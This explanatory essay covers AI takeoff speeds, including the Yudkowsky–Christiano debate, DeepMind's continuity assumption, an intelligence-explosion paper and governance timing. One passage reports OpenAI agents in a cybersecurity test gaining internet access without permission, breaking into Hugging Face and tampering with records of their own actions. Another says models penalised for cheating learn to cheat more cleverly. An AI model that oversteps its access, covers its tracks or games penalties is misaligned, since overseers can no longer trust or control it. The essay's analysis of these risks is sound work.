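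Anyone who tracked only training computation would therefore have missed a major source of progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the trend for reasoning models began about nine months ahead of the old trend and then rose faster. This is the best recent case of an overlooked method taking the lead, and it supports the rejoinder to Christiano. But the jump was much smaller than the one Yudkowsky has in mind. Bengio and colleagues describe the advance as quick and steady, and a gain spread over nine months is not evidence of an overnight leap.

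### What each side would count as evidence

Yudkowsky and Christiano have found it hard to name an observation that would settle their disagreement about takeoff speeds. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes one attempt. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance, and Christiano an 8% chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores.

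Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so it doubles the odds in favour of his view. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would move to 67% for Yudkowsky's if the forecasts followed from the views. That is doubtful, because each forecast also depended on a guess about how hard Olympiad problems are for computers. Failure would have been even weaker evidence, moving the odds towards Christiano's view by only about 10%.

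Economic data should offer a better test than benchmark scores, since smooth scores fit both views. Christiano expects AI to earn large and growing sums, and economic growth to speed up visibly, well before AI surpasses people at everything. Yudkowsky thinks the world could look fairly ordinary until shortly before the end. The supplement points out that researchers can draw a gradual curve through the methods that led up to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, even though its victory came as a shock. The two sides would have to agree in advance on a measure and on how large a departure from its trend counts as a discontinuity.

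Christiano's forecasts show why a gradual takeoff could still be alarming. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three public lectures he gave in November 2026. He expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research, and he would probably slow development now. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who summarizes Christiano's position as a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. According to thezvi, this picture is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano's alarm comes from the speed he now expects and does not depend on Yudkowsky's threshold.

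### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind bases its safety planning partly on a version of Christiano's view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on approximate continuity, meaning no large jumps in general capability as long as the inputs grow gradually. The paper says that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, DeepMind's researchers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. Continuity lets them test their methods on each generation and find mistaken assumptions before the stakes rise. They can also plan for the capabilities that the next few increases in scale might bring, and leave more powerful systems until later.

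The paper observes that AI progress does not appear to be as discontinuous as the imagined leap from chatbots to the end of human work. The ECI supports this, since even the uncertain jump at GPT-4 amounts to less than two years of progress. But ruling out so large a leap is not enough for the plan, which needs steps small enough for a safety method that worked on the last model to work on the next. Nobody has measured how small that is, so a smooth capability curve cannot show that the steps are small enough.

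The continuity assumption also concerns only general capability, while much of the plan concerns particular abilities. To guard against misuse, Google DeepMind defines levels of specific dangerous capabilities and times its protections by forecasting when models will reach them. Even if general capability rose smoothly, one of these capabilities could appear abruptly, as the ability to add long numbers did in small transformers. The assumption is therefore not enough to support the forecasts.

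Continuity in inputs also doesn't limit how much progress can happen in a calendar year. If automated research speeds itself up, then according to the paper, AI may have to take over more of the safety work to keep pace. That might preserve the number of tests, but people would have to trust one AI system's judgment of another, with little time to check it.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

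Chan and colleagues examine how such an acceleration might happen. Chan's co-authors include the neural network pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper focuses on an explosion driven by better software alone, which would compress years of progress into months or less.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that lasted up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million automated researchers, and they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Running that many researchers would also take all the computers that serve OpenAI's customers.

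A large workforce does not guarantee fast progress. The paper lists four frictions: diminishing returns to research, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. It measures diminishing returns with r, the return to research effort, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Estimates of r for three branches of AI research have central values from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. Like the earlier estimates of r, these come from years when computing power was growing.

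With average values from those estimates, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent data suggest, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The calculation begins only once AI has fully automated AI research, and it leaves out shortages of compute and data.

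The same formula distinguishes a change in the rate of progress from a sudden jump in its level. Nine doublings would take 40.5 months at the original pace, so completing them in 17 months would put software about two years ahead of its old trend. That would be dramatic by ordinary standards, but far short of the ten years that AI Impacts calls a substantial discontinuity. Like the simplest growth equation, the formula cannot hold for long afterwards, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because it reaches infinity after 18.75 months.

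Training time could turn a smooth acceleration into visible jumps. The largest training runs can take three months or more. If research moved ten times as fast as today, but each new model still took three months to train and developers could not improve models between training runs, each model would be two and a half years of today's progress ahead of the last. Developers might avoid these jumps by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. The paper found no direct evidence on how much improvement that would allow.

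The evidence on the other frictions is thin or mixed. After 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain even the current pace, but in mathematics and programming models can learn from their own checked attempts. METR's investigation of Anthropic gives a rough idea of the frictions' combined effect today. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. Over the same period, the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. The productivity figure is an informal self-report, but the size of the gap suggests that something other than labour still limits progress.

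Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for an explosion. But CSET, which held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, notes that some observers regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Warnings and whether tests carry over

Continuity matters because problems can appear in weaker systems before stronger ones make them disastrous. In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own actions. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents lacked the ambition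 to take over, however, and did not treat people as obstacles. If AI had gone in one step from harmless agents to ones that could defeat a government, nobody would have had this warning.

A warning is useful only if what people learn from it still applies to the next system. Christiano says that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Test results then improve while the problem remains. This can happen however fast progress is and however large its steps are, but each additional step gives developers another chance to discover the problem.

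Even if AI improves smoothly, some system will be the first that could overpower people if it tried. Every earlier test will have involved systems that could not. If the steps are small, the last safe system will resemble the first dangerous one, but nobody will have experience with the dangerous one in advance. This helps to explain why the book's supplement says that its main conclusion, that superintelligence would kill everyone, does not need a fast takeoff. The argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. Yudkowsky and Soares think thresholds matter mainly because they leave less time to act.

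### Time to respond and the size of a lead

Some dangers don't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The table covers three cases in which the best ECI score keeps rising smoothly, one at its recent pace of 14 points a year and two at faster paces.

| Pace of progress | Time to gain 5 points | Gain while a law takes a year to pass | Gap between developers three months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
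| Recent | 4.3 months | 14 points | 3.5 points |
| Twice as fast | 2.1 months | 28 points | 7 points |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 140 points | 35 points |

At the recent pace, a month-long safety test would end well before the best system gained 5 points. At ten times that pace, the system would gain more than 11 points during the test. An investigation as long as the 11 weeks METR's researchers spent at Anthropic would then see as much progress as about two years at today's rate.

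Some defences are much harder to speed up than others. In cybersecurity, AI could help find and fix flaws, so attack and defence might accelerate together. Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more broadly that if a century of technological progress took only a few years, governments would face consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession.

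Estimates of the time available can also shorten almost overnight. After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of one in 2027 below 50% and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year. The post also distinguishes the date when AI gains some ability from the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could pass before most people had seen any effect of the ability.

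Whether institutions can use a warning depends partly on who receives it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside the leading laboratories. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that organisations like METR currently get access only if the companies allow it. If only one company can see a series of small steps, a government may perceive them as a single jump.

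A fast takeoff also magnifies the leader's advantage. In the table, a three-month lead grows from 3.5 points to 35, twice the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, although the follower is never more than three months behind. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresaw this might threaten or attack first. However, Christiano doubts that the laboratories could prevent the theft of a very powerful system or the techniques behind it. Theft would shrink the lead and give the leader more to lose by slowing down.

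A level jump would create a different problem. Suppose one developer's new model is 35 points better than any before it, and progress then returns to 14 points a year. Rivals on the old trend would need two and a half years to catch up, or less if they worked out the method. Nobody could have studied the intermediate systems, because none would exist. But institutions that survived the first shock would have about as much time to prepare for later advances as they have now.

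A discontinuous takeoff would require different remedies from a smooth one. The Centre for the Governance of AI's (GovAI) summary of the September paper includes a speed limit on capability growth among its proposals. Such a limit could work if capabilities accelerated smoothly, since regulators could measure each gain and order a pause. It might fail if capabilities jumped, because a single training run could exceed the limit before anyone had tested the result. To guard against a jump, developers would have to raise inputs in small steps and test models during training, and even then a sharp enough threshold could fall between two tests.
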